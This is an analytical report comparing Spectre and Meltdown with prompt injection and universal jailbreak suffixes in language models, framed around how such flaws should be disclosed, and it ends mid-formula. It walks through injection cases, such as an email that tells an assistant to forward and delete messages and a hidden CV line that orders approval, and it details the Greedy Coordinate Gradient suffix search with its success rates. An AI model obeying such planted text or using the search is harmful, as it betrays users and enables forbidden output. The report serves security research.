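# Spectre and Meltdown as a precedent for language-model flaws that can be mitigated but not fixed

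## Background: processors, language models and vulnerability disclosure

Spectre and Meltdown are security flaws in computer processors that researchers made public on 3 January 2018. They let a malicious program work out the contents of memory that belongs to other programs or to the operating system. They result from techniques that chip designers have used since the 1990s to make processors fast, rather than from a programming error, and removing most of them completely meant designing new chips. For devices already in use, the industry could offer only mitigations, which make an attack harder, rarer or less harmful but leave its cause in place.

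Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have weaknesses that look similar to Spectre and Meltdown. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page may carry them out. A user can add a strange-looking string of characters to a forbidden request and get an answer. Developers block each trick as they learn of it, but people keep finding more. Security researchers usually report a new flaw privately, wait for the repair and then publish, on the assumption that a repair is coming. It is unclear what purpose disclosure serves when a flaw comes from the design and will outlast every patch.

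### Caches, guesses and separate memories

A processor works much faster than main memory can supply it with data. To keep it busy, designers equip the chip with caches, which are small stores that hold copies of recently used data. According to *Technical Perspective*, an introduction to the Spectre research in the magazine Communications of the ACM, reading from cache is about 100 times as fast as reading from main memory. The processor checks the cache first. If the data isn't there, the processor reads it from main memory and stores a copy in the cache.

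A program cannot inspect the cache directly, but it can infer what is there by timing its own reads. A fast read means that the value was already in the cache, so something on the machine used it recently. The elapsed time is a side channel, a measurable by-product of computation that reveals data a program never output.

Even with caches, a processor often has to wait for data from memory. Suppose a program contains the rule "if this number is below the limit, carry on", and the limit has not yet arrived. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced Spectre, puts such a delay at several hundred ticks of the processor's clock. Instead of idling, the processor saves a checkpoint, guesses the answer from the way earlier decisions went, and runs ahead. This is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, the processor has saved the whole wait. If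 it was wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the results, having lost about as much time as it would have lost by idling. The discarded work, which engineers long assumed was harmless, leaves a trace because returning to the checkpoint does not restore the cache. Whatever the abandoned instructions fetched is still there, and a timed read can detect it.

Those leftovers matter because computers depend on keeping programs apart. Each program has its own address space, a private numbering of memory that the processor translates into physical locations using tables. The operating system maintains these tables, which also record what the program may read. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) explains that the kernel, the core of the operating system, traditionally sits in every program's address space too, to make switching between the two quick. A permission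 bit, backed by the hardware, keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory. Meltdown exploits processors that act on that bit a moment too late. Spectre instead manipulates the processor's guesses, so that a victim program reads its own secrets during work that the processor later discards.

Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, privately reported the flaws to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and several other teams found them independently. The companies kept the flaws secret while they prepared updates for a joint announcement in January. According to *when Performance Is Pursued Above All* (2018), a news report in Communications of the ACM, a story in The Register on 2 January 2018 disrupted that plan, and the flaws were made public the next day, six days early. Intel's first response stressed that its chips were "operating as designed". That was true, since a processor's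 specification defines what each instruction must produce, not how long it takes. Updates came quickly, but some did harm. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), given to the US Senate by a vulnerability specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that Intel's update made machines unstable, one from Microsoft stopped some AMD computers from starting, and an early Windows 7 patch for Meltdown mistakenly let any user read kernel memory, which it was supposed to prevent. The number of known variants grew from three in January to a dozen by October. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' own website, had warned that Spectre would "haunt us for quite some time", and about eight years later the industry has still not completely fixed this kind of leak.

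### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes which tokens are likely to come next in a sequence, adds a likely token, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. When a company builds an email assistant on a model, its software combines the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails into a single input for the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces prompt injection to this arrangement, in which the model processes instructions and untrusted data in the same context.

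Special marker tokens show where the developer's part ends and the user's begins, and developers train models to follow them. But a marker is just another token in the sequence, and nothing enforces it the way hardware enforces a permission bit. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a test of how much the markers affect a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral text in five different role markers and built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the role. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only from the markers. The researchers found that style and markers produce much the same internal features, and that style overrides the markers when the two conflict. The model therefore represents text that sounds like a user's as a user's, wherever it came from.

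In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model obeys it as if it came from its legitimate user or developer. Security technologist Bruce Schneier gives an example in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, on his blog Schneier on Security. An attacker emails a user whose AI assistant helps with their mail. The email tells the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent messages to an outside address, then delete those messages and the attacker's email, and the assistant complies.

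A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions in the form of a short story. The user is the attacker, the developer's rules are the target, and anyone harmed is usually outside the conversation.

The software developer Simon Willison complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept confusing the two. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has combined trusted and untrusted text. Many still use the terms loosely. The security company Pillar points out in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two standard catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's and MITRE's, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and a later essay on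 Schneier's blog, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, uses one name for both. The distinction is worth keeping for disclosure, because people who learn that an email assistant is open to injection can disconnect it from the inbox, whereas people who learn how a jailbreak works can use it.

Universal adversarial suffixes are a type of jailbreak. Each is a string, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with many different requests when added to them. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, as repeatedly adjusting the suffix to make a compliant response more likely. The same paper notes that similar automated methods can also write successful prompt injections, so jailbreaks and prompt injections differ more in use than in technique. Attackers don't need a search algorithm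 to find a jailbreak that works across many requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that used combinations of simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models.

### Who tells whom, and when

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can act on it, then publishing it once defences are ready or a deadline passes. The main participants are the finder, who discovers the flaw, the vendor, who makes the product, and sometimes a coordinator, who passes information between them and tries to keep everybody to a common date. The best-established coordinator, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, has done this since 1988. Manion worked there, and his testimony divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation,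 remediation and public awareness. In validation, the vendor confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is. In remediation, it develops and tests the updates and plans the announcement.

The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. It is meant to prevent news of a flaw from spreading before there is a defence, since such news helps attackers more than anyone else. The deadline addresses the worry that a vendor without one will delay acting on the report. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) mentions a 90-day maximum for the large open-source projects whose reports he coordinates, and says their processes are "bursting at the seams" because of the large number of reports now arriving.

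Manion considered disclosure "largely a solved problem" when it involves one finder and one vendor. Both sides know the steps and are usually satisfied with the outcome. He called disclosure involving many vendors unsolved, and used Spectre and Meltdown as his illustration. Intel, AMD and Arm each had to change their products. Microsoft, Google and Apple then had to build on those changes in their operating systems, and cloud companies had to install the results. Adding an organisation to an embargo makes a leak more likely, but an organisation that is left out learns of the flaw only when it is published. The companies told few outsiders, and CERT/CC itself took no part in the coordination before publication.

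Disclosure of prompt injection formally began as a two-party case, between the security company Preamble and OpenAI, the developer of the model GPT-3. Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later a social-media user asked in public whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack", by analogy with an older database attack. Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term, four months before he used it himself. Preamble had reported privately to OpenAI alone, but people could think of the attack without inside knowledge, and it applied to any model that follows instructions in the text it reads.

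Manion also says the process ends when updates and mitigations have been widely deployed. It can end this way for a single Spectre variant, but the processors still guess ahead, which produces the variants.

Language models complicate the disclosure routine in other ways too. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observe that users already expect a model to make mistakes, so one bad output proves little. In their example, a report that a spam filter let one message through is nearly useless, but a report of an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is useful. Repair may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Most consumer models run on the vendor's servers without version numbers that users can see, so after a repair an outsider cannot return to the earlier version to reproduce the problem.

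### Comparisons with older flaws

People who write about prompt injection usually compare it with SQL injection, the database attack that gave it its name. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a careless program pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type SQL that deletes the database's records. The standard protection is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison drew the parallel in September 2022 and hoped for a similar protection in language models, but by mid-month he had published *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since argued against the parallel in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Others prefer to compare prompt injection with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other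 people trust. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) makes that comparison after demonstrating attacks on AI agents built for hacking.

Schneier goes back further, to the telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T sent its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free. A toy whistle from a cereal box made the right tone. AT&T could stop particular tricks by changing the tones or trying to keep them secret, but the underlying flaw remained. The problem ended only with Signaling System 7, a redesign that became a standard in the 1980s and moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier sees the same mixture of data and commands in language models but doubts that the same fix is available, because a model is useful only to the extent that the text it reads changes what it does.

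The telephone case is encouraging in one respect, because a redesign ended a whole kind of attack. Whether a language model can be redesigned in this way is an open question. The later essay on Schneier's blog calls prompt injection unsolvable but also says that nobody knows how much of it is inherent in how models work and how much comes from how developers train them.

Explicit comparisons with Spectre are rare. The most exact is in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), which borrows a definition from research on speculative execution. Under that definition, a program is secure if guessing ahead leaks nothing that the same program would not leak when run strictly in order. Dongol applies this to an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, by comparing it with a hypothetical version that follows the same plan and never obeys untrusted text. Any leak that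 occurs only in the real agent is attributed to the injection. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is secure in this sense if a monitor outside the model withdraws the dangerous tools when the agent first reads untrusted content and never gives them back. The result covers injections that trigger a single action, and it excludes agents whose model chooses every step, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

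Dongol also explains where the analogy fails. In a processor, the barrier can go just before the existing code that would leak. A prompt injection introduces its own leaking action, which the model may perform at any time after reading it, so the barrier has to be in place by the time the model first reads untrusted content.

Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, draws a looser parallel on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He focuses less on prompt injection than on what an agent leaves behind when it acts on a guess about what its user wants and then backtracks, such as stale files or summaries it sent to someone else's server. His economic argument is stronger. He argues that sound remedies for Spectre exist, but they slow chips down or require several companies to act together, and each company can say that the cleanup is somebody else's job. He expects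 the same problem with agents. The browser maker Ulaa makes the comparison most bluntly in a blog post, *The Spectre of AI*, arguing that in both cases the vulnerability is the capability. Ulaa gives no source for its claim that giving up speculation would reduce a processor's performance by 20 to 40 percent.

None of the three covers how anyone should report or announce such a flaw. The evidence on that comes from how processor companies have handled these flaws since June 2017, and model developers since Preamble's email of May 2022.

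## What makes a flaw class-wide: how Spectre and Meltdown work

A flaw is class-wide when its cause is a design feature that many independent products share, so that repairing one instance leaves others. An instance is one concrete way of exploiting the flaw, such as a single vulnerable piece of code. Spectre fits this definition closely, but Meltdown fits it only in part because the two attacks work differently.

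Horn (2018) announced three variants. Variants 1 and 2, "bounds check bypass" and "branch target injection", are Spectre, and variant 3, "rogue data cache load", is Meltdown.

### Leaking one byte with variant 1

Kocher and colleagues explain variant 1 with two lines of code:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Suppose these lines belong to a trusted program, such as the kernel or an encryption library, and x comes from an outsider. The list array1 holds bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The "if" is a bounds check, which lets the next line run only when x is a position inside the list. That line looks up the byte at position x, multiplies it by 256 and reads array2 at that offset. Since array2 is 65,536 (256 × 256) bytes long, every possible byte value has its own place in it. The code contains no mistake, and if the processor ran it in order, it could never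 read past the end of array1.

The attacker wants to read a byte elsewhere in the program's memory. Suppose array1 has 16 entries and starts at address 1,000, and the secret is at address 5,000 and has the value 83, the code for a capital S. Positions count from the start of the array, so x = 4,000 points at the secret. The bounds check eventually rejects 4,000, but the attack happens before it does.

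The attacker first calls the code several times with valid positions, such as 3 or 7. The branch predictor, a circuit that records how earlier decisions went, then predicts that the check will pass. The paper's demonstration program makes five of these training calls for every malicious one.

Next the attacker removes array1_size and array2 from the cache, either with an instruction that Intel and AMD chips provide or by reading enough unrelated data to push the old contents out. The secret has to be in the cache so that it reaches the processor before array1_size does. It will be there if the program used it recently. Otherwise, the first attempt brings it in and a later one succeeds.

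Now the attacker passes in x = 4,000. The processor needs array1_size for the comparison and has to fetch it from main memory. While it waits, it follows the prediction and reads 83 from address 1,000 + 4,000, which takes almost no time because the value is in the cache. It multiplies 83 by 256 and requests offset 21,248 of array2. Caches store memory in fixed blocks called lines, typically 64 bytes long, so the line that holds bytes 21,248 to 21,311 enters the cache. When array1_size arrives, the processor discards the 83, since 4,000 is not below 16, and continues as though the second line of code had never run. But the cache line from array2 stays in the cache.

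Finally, the attacker reads array2 at offsets 0, 256, 512 and so on up to 65,280, and times each of the 256 reads. Only the read at 21,248 is fast, so the byte is 21,248 ÷ 256 = 83. To get the next byte, the attacker sets x to 4,001 and starts again.

This last step assumes that the attacker can read array2. An attacker who can't read it can instead call the function again with a valid position and time the whole call, which tends to be quicker if the byte at that position is also 83. By trying positions that hold different known values, the attacker eventually identifies the secret.

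On a Surface Pro 3 tablet, the unoptimised demonstration read about 10 kilobytes per second. The tablet's processor ran far enough ahead that the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the read that leaks. Kocher and colleagues also wrote a JavaScript version, which read private memory from the Chrome process running it. JavaScript has no instruction for emptying the cache, so the script pushed data out with about 2,000 reads. Chrome deliberately made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the script used a second thread, which only counted down, as a clock.

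### Variant 2 and Meltdown

Variant 2 exploits a different prediction. Some instructions, called indirect branches, jump to an address that the program computes as it runs. To avoid waiting for the address, the processor uses a table called the branch target buffer to look up where similar jumps went before. The table identifies each jump by only part of its address, so a jump in the attacker's program can create an entry that the processor later uses for a jump in the victim's. The victim then speculatively runs code at an address the attacker chose.

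That place has to contain a gadget, a short run of existing instructions that happens to read memory and leave a trace in the cache. Kocher and colleagues tested this on a small Windows program that repeatedly hashed a secret key together with the start of a file. They found several usable gadgets in a standard Windows library and used one, two instructions long, to read the program's memory. A programmer could in principle find and protect every bounds check vulnerable to variant 1, but variant 2 can send the processor down paths that do not exist in the program as written.

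In Meltdown, the attacker's own program tries to read an address in the kernel, without needing a victim program's cooperation or a trained predictor. As Lipp and colleagues describe it, the processor looks up the address and checks the permission bit in parallel. Affected chips fetch the forbidden value, pass it to the instructions that follow, and raise the error only when the read is due to be made final. Before then, a following instruction uses the secret byte to pick one of 256 places in the attacker's array, and the attacker recovers the byte by timing, as in variant 1. Lipp and colleagues spaced these places 4,096 bytes apart instead of 256 because processors often fetch neighbouring cache lines in advance, which could produce false hits, but don't do so across a 4,096-byte boundary.

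Meltdown has to leak the value before the error stops it. If the error comes first, the value usually reads as zero and the program tries again. On one Intel desktop chip, the team read up to 582 kilobytes per second, with as few as 0.003 percent of bytes wrong, when the data was already in the nearest cache. They read data from main memory at 3.2 kilobytes per second. Access to kernel memory exposed almost everything in the machine's memory, because Linux and Apple's OS X mapped all physical memory into the kernel's part of each address space, and Windows mapped most of it.

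### Why a correct processor can still leak

Timing attacks on caches were more than ten years old by 2018. The older attacks revealed information only about work that a program actually did, so developers of encryption software could protect the few routines that handled secrets. Spectre leaks the results of work that the processor does speculatively and then discards, so it can reach data that no routine is using at the time.

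To find out how fundamental the problem is, several Google engineers who worked on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, built a mathematical model that describes the same computer in two ways (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019, *Spectre is here to stay*). The architectural state, σ, is what the specification covers, namely the contents of memory and registers and the current position in the program. The microarchitectural state, μ, is everything inside the chip, including the cache and the predictor's records. A function R maps each μ to the σ it represents. Many μ represent the same σ, because the same memory contents can go with many cache states.

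In this model, a chip is correct if, whenever the specification leads from σ to σ′, the chip can go from some μ with R(μ) = σ to some μ′ with R(μ′) = σ′. The definition does not restrict how many steps the chip takes or which of the many suitable μ′ it ends in.

A program can store information in the parts of the chip's state that the specification leaves open. For example, a program might receive a 0 or a 1, read a certain address only if it received a 1, and then erase its input. Both runs finish in the same state according to the specification, but the chip's internal state differs because only the run that received a 1 put the address in the cache. Anyone who can time a later read of that address can recover the bit.

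Making the clock less precise makes the attack slower and more complicated but doesn't prevent it, as Mcilroy and colleagues show. They define a clock loosely, as a counter C that never runs backwards and whose reading after n steps stays within a bound B of a steady rate r, so that |C(n) − rn| ≤ B. If the cache saves δ steps each time, repeating the operation about max(B, B/r) ÷ δ times makes the total difference larger than the clock's error. In their example, a read takes 3 ticks from the nearest cache and 12 from the next one. At 3 gigahertz the difference is 3 nanoseconds, while programming languages typically offer clocks with a resolution of 1,000 nanoseconds. Repeating the operation 334 times builds up a difference of 1,002 nanoseconds, which the clock can register.

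This depends on the program being able to trigger the same saving repeatedly. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that it nearly always can, because an optimisation that stopped after a certain number of uses would save only a fixed amount of time and would hardly help a long program. They also consider a chip that hides the saving by making the program wait later. Such a chip would have to give back all the time it had saved to keep its clock within the bound, which would make the optimisation pointless. The argument covers "nearly all optimizations" but is not a proof about every one. It requires only some hidden state that affects speed and a clock of any quality.

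Speculative execution makes a side channel harmful by putting secrets into it. Mcilroy and colleagues describe the worst outcome as a universal read gadget, a routine that can read any address in the memory of a process (a running program with its own address space). They concluded that on most processors of the time, an attacker could build one in most programming languages that have a timer, including languages whose rules forbid such reads.

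Spectre attacks can exploit how a program handles different types of object, as well as its bounds checks. An attacker can train the processor to predict objects whose second field holds an address, then supply an object whose second field holds a number the attacker has chosen. The processor briefly treats that number as an address and reads whatever is stored there.

The team built working gadgets in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run. The C++ version leaked more than a kilobyte per second with 99.99 percent accuracy, and the JavaScript version, which used a coarse clock, leaked more than 10 bytes per second. These gadgets can read memory but not change it, and the team tested only attacks within a single process. Such attacks were still a serious risk for a browser, which might keep data from several websites in one process. Chrome stopped relying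 on the rules of JavaScript to keep sites apart and moved them into separate processes.

McIlroy and colleagues call these leaks design flaws rather than bugs because they "do not arise from errata". Errata are the ways a finished chip departs from its specification, so a chip with none would leak in the same way.

The gap is therefore in the specification. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces it to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, a computer has counted as correct if it produces the right results, however long it takes. This definition was useful because it let the same software run on many machines, fast or slow. Hill and colleagues call it Architecture 1.0 and want a successor that also rules out leaks through timing. Kocher and colleagues similarly concluded that specifications would have to define what a processor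 may reveal, and that makers would then have to build processors that comply.

### Four tests of a class-wide flaw

Spectre suggests four tests for deciding whether some other flaw is class-wide:

1. The cause is a feature that people want.
2. Independent makers share the cause.
3. The product behaves as specified.
4. New instances come from varying the parts of the attack.

Speculation is hard to give up, even though switching it off would end the flaw. Hill and colleagues note that Intel's Skylake chips can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once, which requires predicting the outcome of branches. They conjecture that makers would struggle to deliver a viable fast processor without speculation, though they give no figure for the loss. Makers had few easy alternatives because, as 2019 slides by Kocher and colleagues point out, the gains from raising clock speeds were mostly exhausted.

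When a flaw affects chips from independent makers, there is no common component to repair. A bug in a popular software library can also affect thousands of products, but one corrected version of the library repairs them all. Kocher and colleagues confirmed Spectre on chips from Intel and AMD and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone processors based on Arm's architecture. Mcilroy and colleagues write that MIPS, IBM and Oracle had also reported affected products by early 2019. These companies design their own circuits and keep the details secret, so each had to work out its own response.

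When a product behaves as specified, its maker has no failed test to investigate. McIlroy and colleagues point out that even a processor mathematically proven correct could leak data, because the proof would cover only what the specification mentions.

Whether reports keep arriving depends on whether attackers can vary the attack. A Spectre attack has three parts: a way to make the processor run ahead on a wrong guess, code that turns a secret into a trace, and a way to measure the trace. An attacker can replace any of them. In the original paper, Kocher and colleagues sketched versions that did not use the contents of the cache. In one, speculative work keeps the chip's multiplication unit busy for a time that depends on the secret, which delays the next multiplication. They had not built these versions, but they warned that "virtually any observable effect" of speculative work could leak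 information.

Other researchers soon found new ways to make the processor run ahead on a wrong prediction. One set of attacks manipulated the separate predictor that processors use for function returns. Variant 4 exploited the processor's prediction that a pending write to memory won't affect a later read. When that prediction is wrong, the read briefly receives a value that the program has already replaced.

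In *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018) sorted Spectre attacks by the predictor involved and by how the attacker trains it. An attacker can train a predictor from inside the victim's process or from another process, using either the victim's own branch or a different one that the predictor confuses with it. By working through these four combinations for each predictor, the team found four training strategies that earlier work had overlooked. They found two new Meltdown-type attacks with the same approach. They also tested defences and found that most, including some already in use, did not stop every variant.

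A new attack counts as a new variant here only if it belongs to the class and existing mitigations do not stop it. In NetSpectre, the attacker sends network packets to a machine and never runs a program on it. Canella and colleagues count it as an existing variant in a new setting, and Hill and colleagues report that the defences against it resemble those for variant 1. At the time, it leaked less than one bit per minute. NetSpectre was important because many people had relied on attackers needing to run code on the victim's machine, and it removed that limit.

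Baumann, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Triosecuris* that Spectre attacks, including universal read gadgets, still sometimes succeed against the Linux kernel after years of work by many developers.

### Why Meltdown only partly qualifies

A processor vulnerable to Meltdown still behaves as specified, because a program that reads kernel memory receives an error and never officially receives the value. Lipp and colleagues call the design a legitimate choice, since programs don't normally read kernel memory and the discarded value was supposed to stay invisible. Canella and colleagues are more critical and describe Meltdown as a failure to respect the hardware's own protection boundaries. The milder view fits the specification better, because the specification describes only results, but the criticism explains why Meltdown was easier to repair than Spectre.

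Meltdown depends on out-of-order execution, the practice of running instructions as soon as their inputs are ready, which customers want. But the attack also needs the processor to pass a forbidden value to later instructions. Ordinary programs gain almost nothing from that, so the flaw fails the test of being a feature that people want. Lipp and colleagues ran a simplified test on AMD and Arm chips and found that these also kept executing instructions after an illegal access. Yet the full attack failed on all the Arm-based chips they tried except a Samsung design, and on every AMD chip, so AMD had the speed of out-of-order execution without this leak. According to Canella and colleagues, the chip only has to replace the forbidden value with a dummy, as AMD's processors did and Intel's have done since a generation called Whiskey Lake.

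Meltdown affected processors from several makers, although Kocher and colleagues described it in January 2018 as specific to Intel. Besides the Samsung design, Hill and colleagues list some processors from Apple, Arm and IBM as affected. These makers had independently chosen to check permissions late, while other makers had chosen differently.

Varying the attack produced more instances. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) lists Foreshadow, RIDL, ZombieLoad and Fallout, which leak data from other small stores inside the processor. In *Fallout* (2019), Minkin, Moghimi and colleagues used data from the store buffer to reconstruct what the kernel had recently written. One of the new attacks that Canella and colleagues found even worked on AMD chips, and they warned against assuming that AMD's processors or Intel's latest were completely immune. Removing the original Meltdown therefore did not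 remove all its variants. But Canella and colleagues describe a remedy that applies to the whole type, which is to stop the processor from passing real data to later instructions when an instruction fails its check.

No equivalent rule exists for Spectre, because the processor has no failed permission check to act on. In the worked example, the permission bit for address 5,000 allows the program to read it. The attacker breaks the rule "x must be below array1_size", which exists only in software. Canella and colleagues compare the victim to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into misusing its legitimate authority. Hill and colleagues make the same point about browsers, where the hardware cannot detect the barriers between pieces of JavaScript. To stop the leak, designers must either restrict speculation generally or find a way to give the processor the software's rules.

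*Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre* (Hill, 2019), a summary for a talk, notes that software and hardware fixes exist for Meltdown and calls Spectre "scary". Nobody has proved that Spectre is beyond repair. Hill and colleagues expected new hardware to deal with variant 2 fairly easily, and thought that novel designs might deal with variants 1 and 4. But those repairs change how processors speculate or what software can expect of them, whereas makers could remove the original Meltdown from new chips without losing anything customers valued. Spectre is therefore the main precedent for a flaw that people must live with, while Meltdown is a precedent for a large but ordinary repair, in which mitigations protect old machines until new ones replace them.

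## Whether prompt injection and universal suffixes are class-wide in the same sense

Prompt injection fits the definition of a class-wide flaw nearly as well as Spectre does. Universal suffixes fit it less well, because nobody wants a model that responds to strings of nonsense. The test of whether the product behaves as specified is hard to apply to either, because no language model has a specification exact enough to check its behavior against.

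### From a planted document to an unwanted action

The National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 post, by its technical director David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to screen job applicants. The developer's instruction tells the model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One applicant adds a hidden line, perhaps in white letters on a white page, that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter's software extracts the text without its colour and joins it to the developer's instruction in one sequence. The model then predicts what comes next, which may well be an approval. If the software also books interviews, an applicant who only sent in a CV has caused an action that neither the recruiter nor the developer wanted.

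An attacker can change the carrier, the wording and the action independently, as with the parts of a Spectre attack. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) lists carriers such as web pages, document metadata, images, video transcripts and database records, which do nothing until a model reads them. Some researchers have hidden instructions in academic papers to get favourable reviews from AI reviewers. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

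Models from independent developers share the vulnerability to prompt injection. McHugh and colleagues work for Preamble, which sells defences, but the early tests they describe covered GPT-3 and three models that OpenAI did not make. They also summarise a benchmark by Yi and others in which every model tested was vulnerable and the more capable ones followed planted instructions more often.

That last result fits Schneier's point that the text a model reads has to be able to change what it does. The cause is therefore close to something people want, as when a user tells an assistant to follow the instructions in an email.

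### Why the cure for SQL injection has no counterpart

David C points out that sending the command and the visitor's text to a database separately stops SQL injection, because the database carries out the command and treats the text as data to store or use.

A model uses its input only to predict the next token. The developer's instruction and the CV affect that prediction through the same channel. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to give priority to instructions, but David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that does not make one.

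David C calls a language model a confused deputy, the term Canella and colleagues used for the victim of a Spectre attack. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, for example by making it check who it is acting for. A model, however, is an "inherently confusable deputy", because its developers have no reliable way to build in that check. David C concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

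A model, unlike a processor under a Spectre attack, receives the rule that the attacker wants to break, but it receives both the rule and the attacker's input as text. This is a strong argument about current models but not a proof about all possible ones. David C writes only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection.

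### How the suffix search works

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned jailbreaking into an optimisation problem. They searched for a string that makes a model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to answer. They targeted only these first few words, rather than a particular harmful answer, since a request can have many such answers.

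Suppose there are several forbidden requests x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a compliant opening y₁, y₂ and so on, and several open models whose internal numbers anyone can download. The search looks for one suffix s that minimises

Σ over models m, Σ over requests j, of −log pₘ(yⱼ | xⱼ followed by s)

Here pₘ is the probability that model m assigns to the opening. The negative logarithm is large when the opening is unlikely, so minimizing the sum makes compliance likely across all the requests and models at once.

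Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. Vicuna, one of the open models, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are some 640,000 ways to change a single token, too many to test at every step. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, narrows them down:

1. Compute the gradient, which estimates how much each possible replacement would change the sum.
2. Keep the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions, 5,120 in all.
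3. Pick 512 of these at random and calculate the sum exactly for each.
4. Adopt the best one and start again, for 500 rounds.

The search starts with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests for the small version of Vicuna. It worked on all 25 and on 98 of 100 new requests. On Meta's Llama 2, the success rates were 88 percent for the requests used in the search and 84 percent for new ones.

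Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes developed on open models on closed ones, whose internals they could not inspect. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests that succeeded.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With one suffix from four open models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

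The PaLM-2 figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each request and counted the attack as a success if any of them complied.

The companies have since replaced all five models, so these rates don't show how well the same method works on their successors. Research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited in 2026 shows that universal jailbreaks still exist, although that research used simpler techniques than this search.

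### The string, the search or the model

A company that learns of a suffix can block that exact string within hours. But anyone with the open models can run the search again from a different random start and get another string, as Zou and colleagues did. They also obtained a third suffix by adding two more open models to the search. In this report's terms, each string is an instance, and blocking it removes only that instance.

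The flaw is that a model trained to refuse can still produce the forbidden answer, and some inputs make it do so. The search that produces the strings is a tool for exploiting this flaw, like the program that Kocher and colleagues wrote to demonstrate Spectre, and withdrawing it would leave the models as they were. A report that contains only a string therefore describes very little of the problem. Developers can learn much more from a report of the search, but so can attackers.

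Suffixes easily pass the test of new instances and, with a qualification, the test of independent makers. Zou and colleagues suspect that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna's makers trained it on ChatGPT's output. Some model makers may therefore have copied the flaw along with the training data, unlike the chip companies, which arrived at the same flaw by designing their own circuits.

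It is harder to say whether suffixes exploit a feature users want. Users want models that know a great deal and understand unusual wording, and both traits make jailbreaks in general easier. But no user benefits when a nonsense string overrides a refusal, so in this respect suffixes resemble Meltdown more than Spectre. Suffixes alone worked on Claude 2 only 2 percent of the time, which may be comparable to AMD's immunity to Meltdown. That resistance did not extend to all jailbreaks, since Zou and colleagues got a harmful answer from Claude 2 by playing a word game with it first and then adding the suffix.

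### Behaviours that keep some probability

There are two mathematical arguments for the stronger claim that some of these weaknesses are unavoidable. The first, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), concerns behaviour that training makes rare but does not eliminate.

Wolf and colleagues describe a model's output as a mixture of two parts:

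P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

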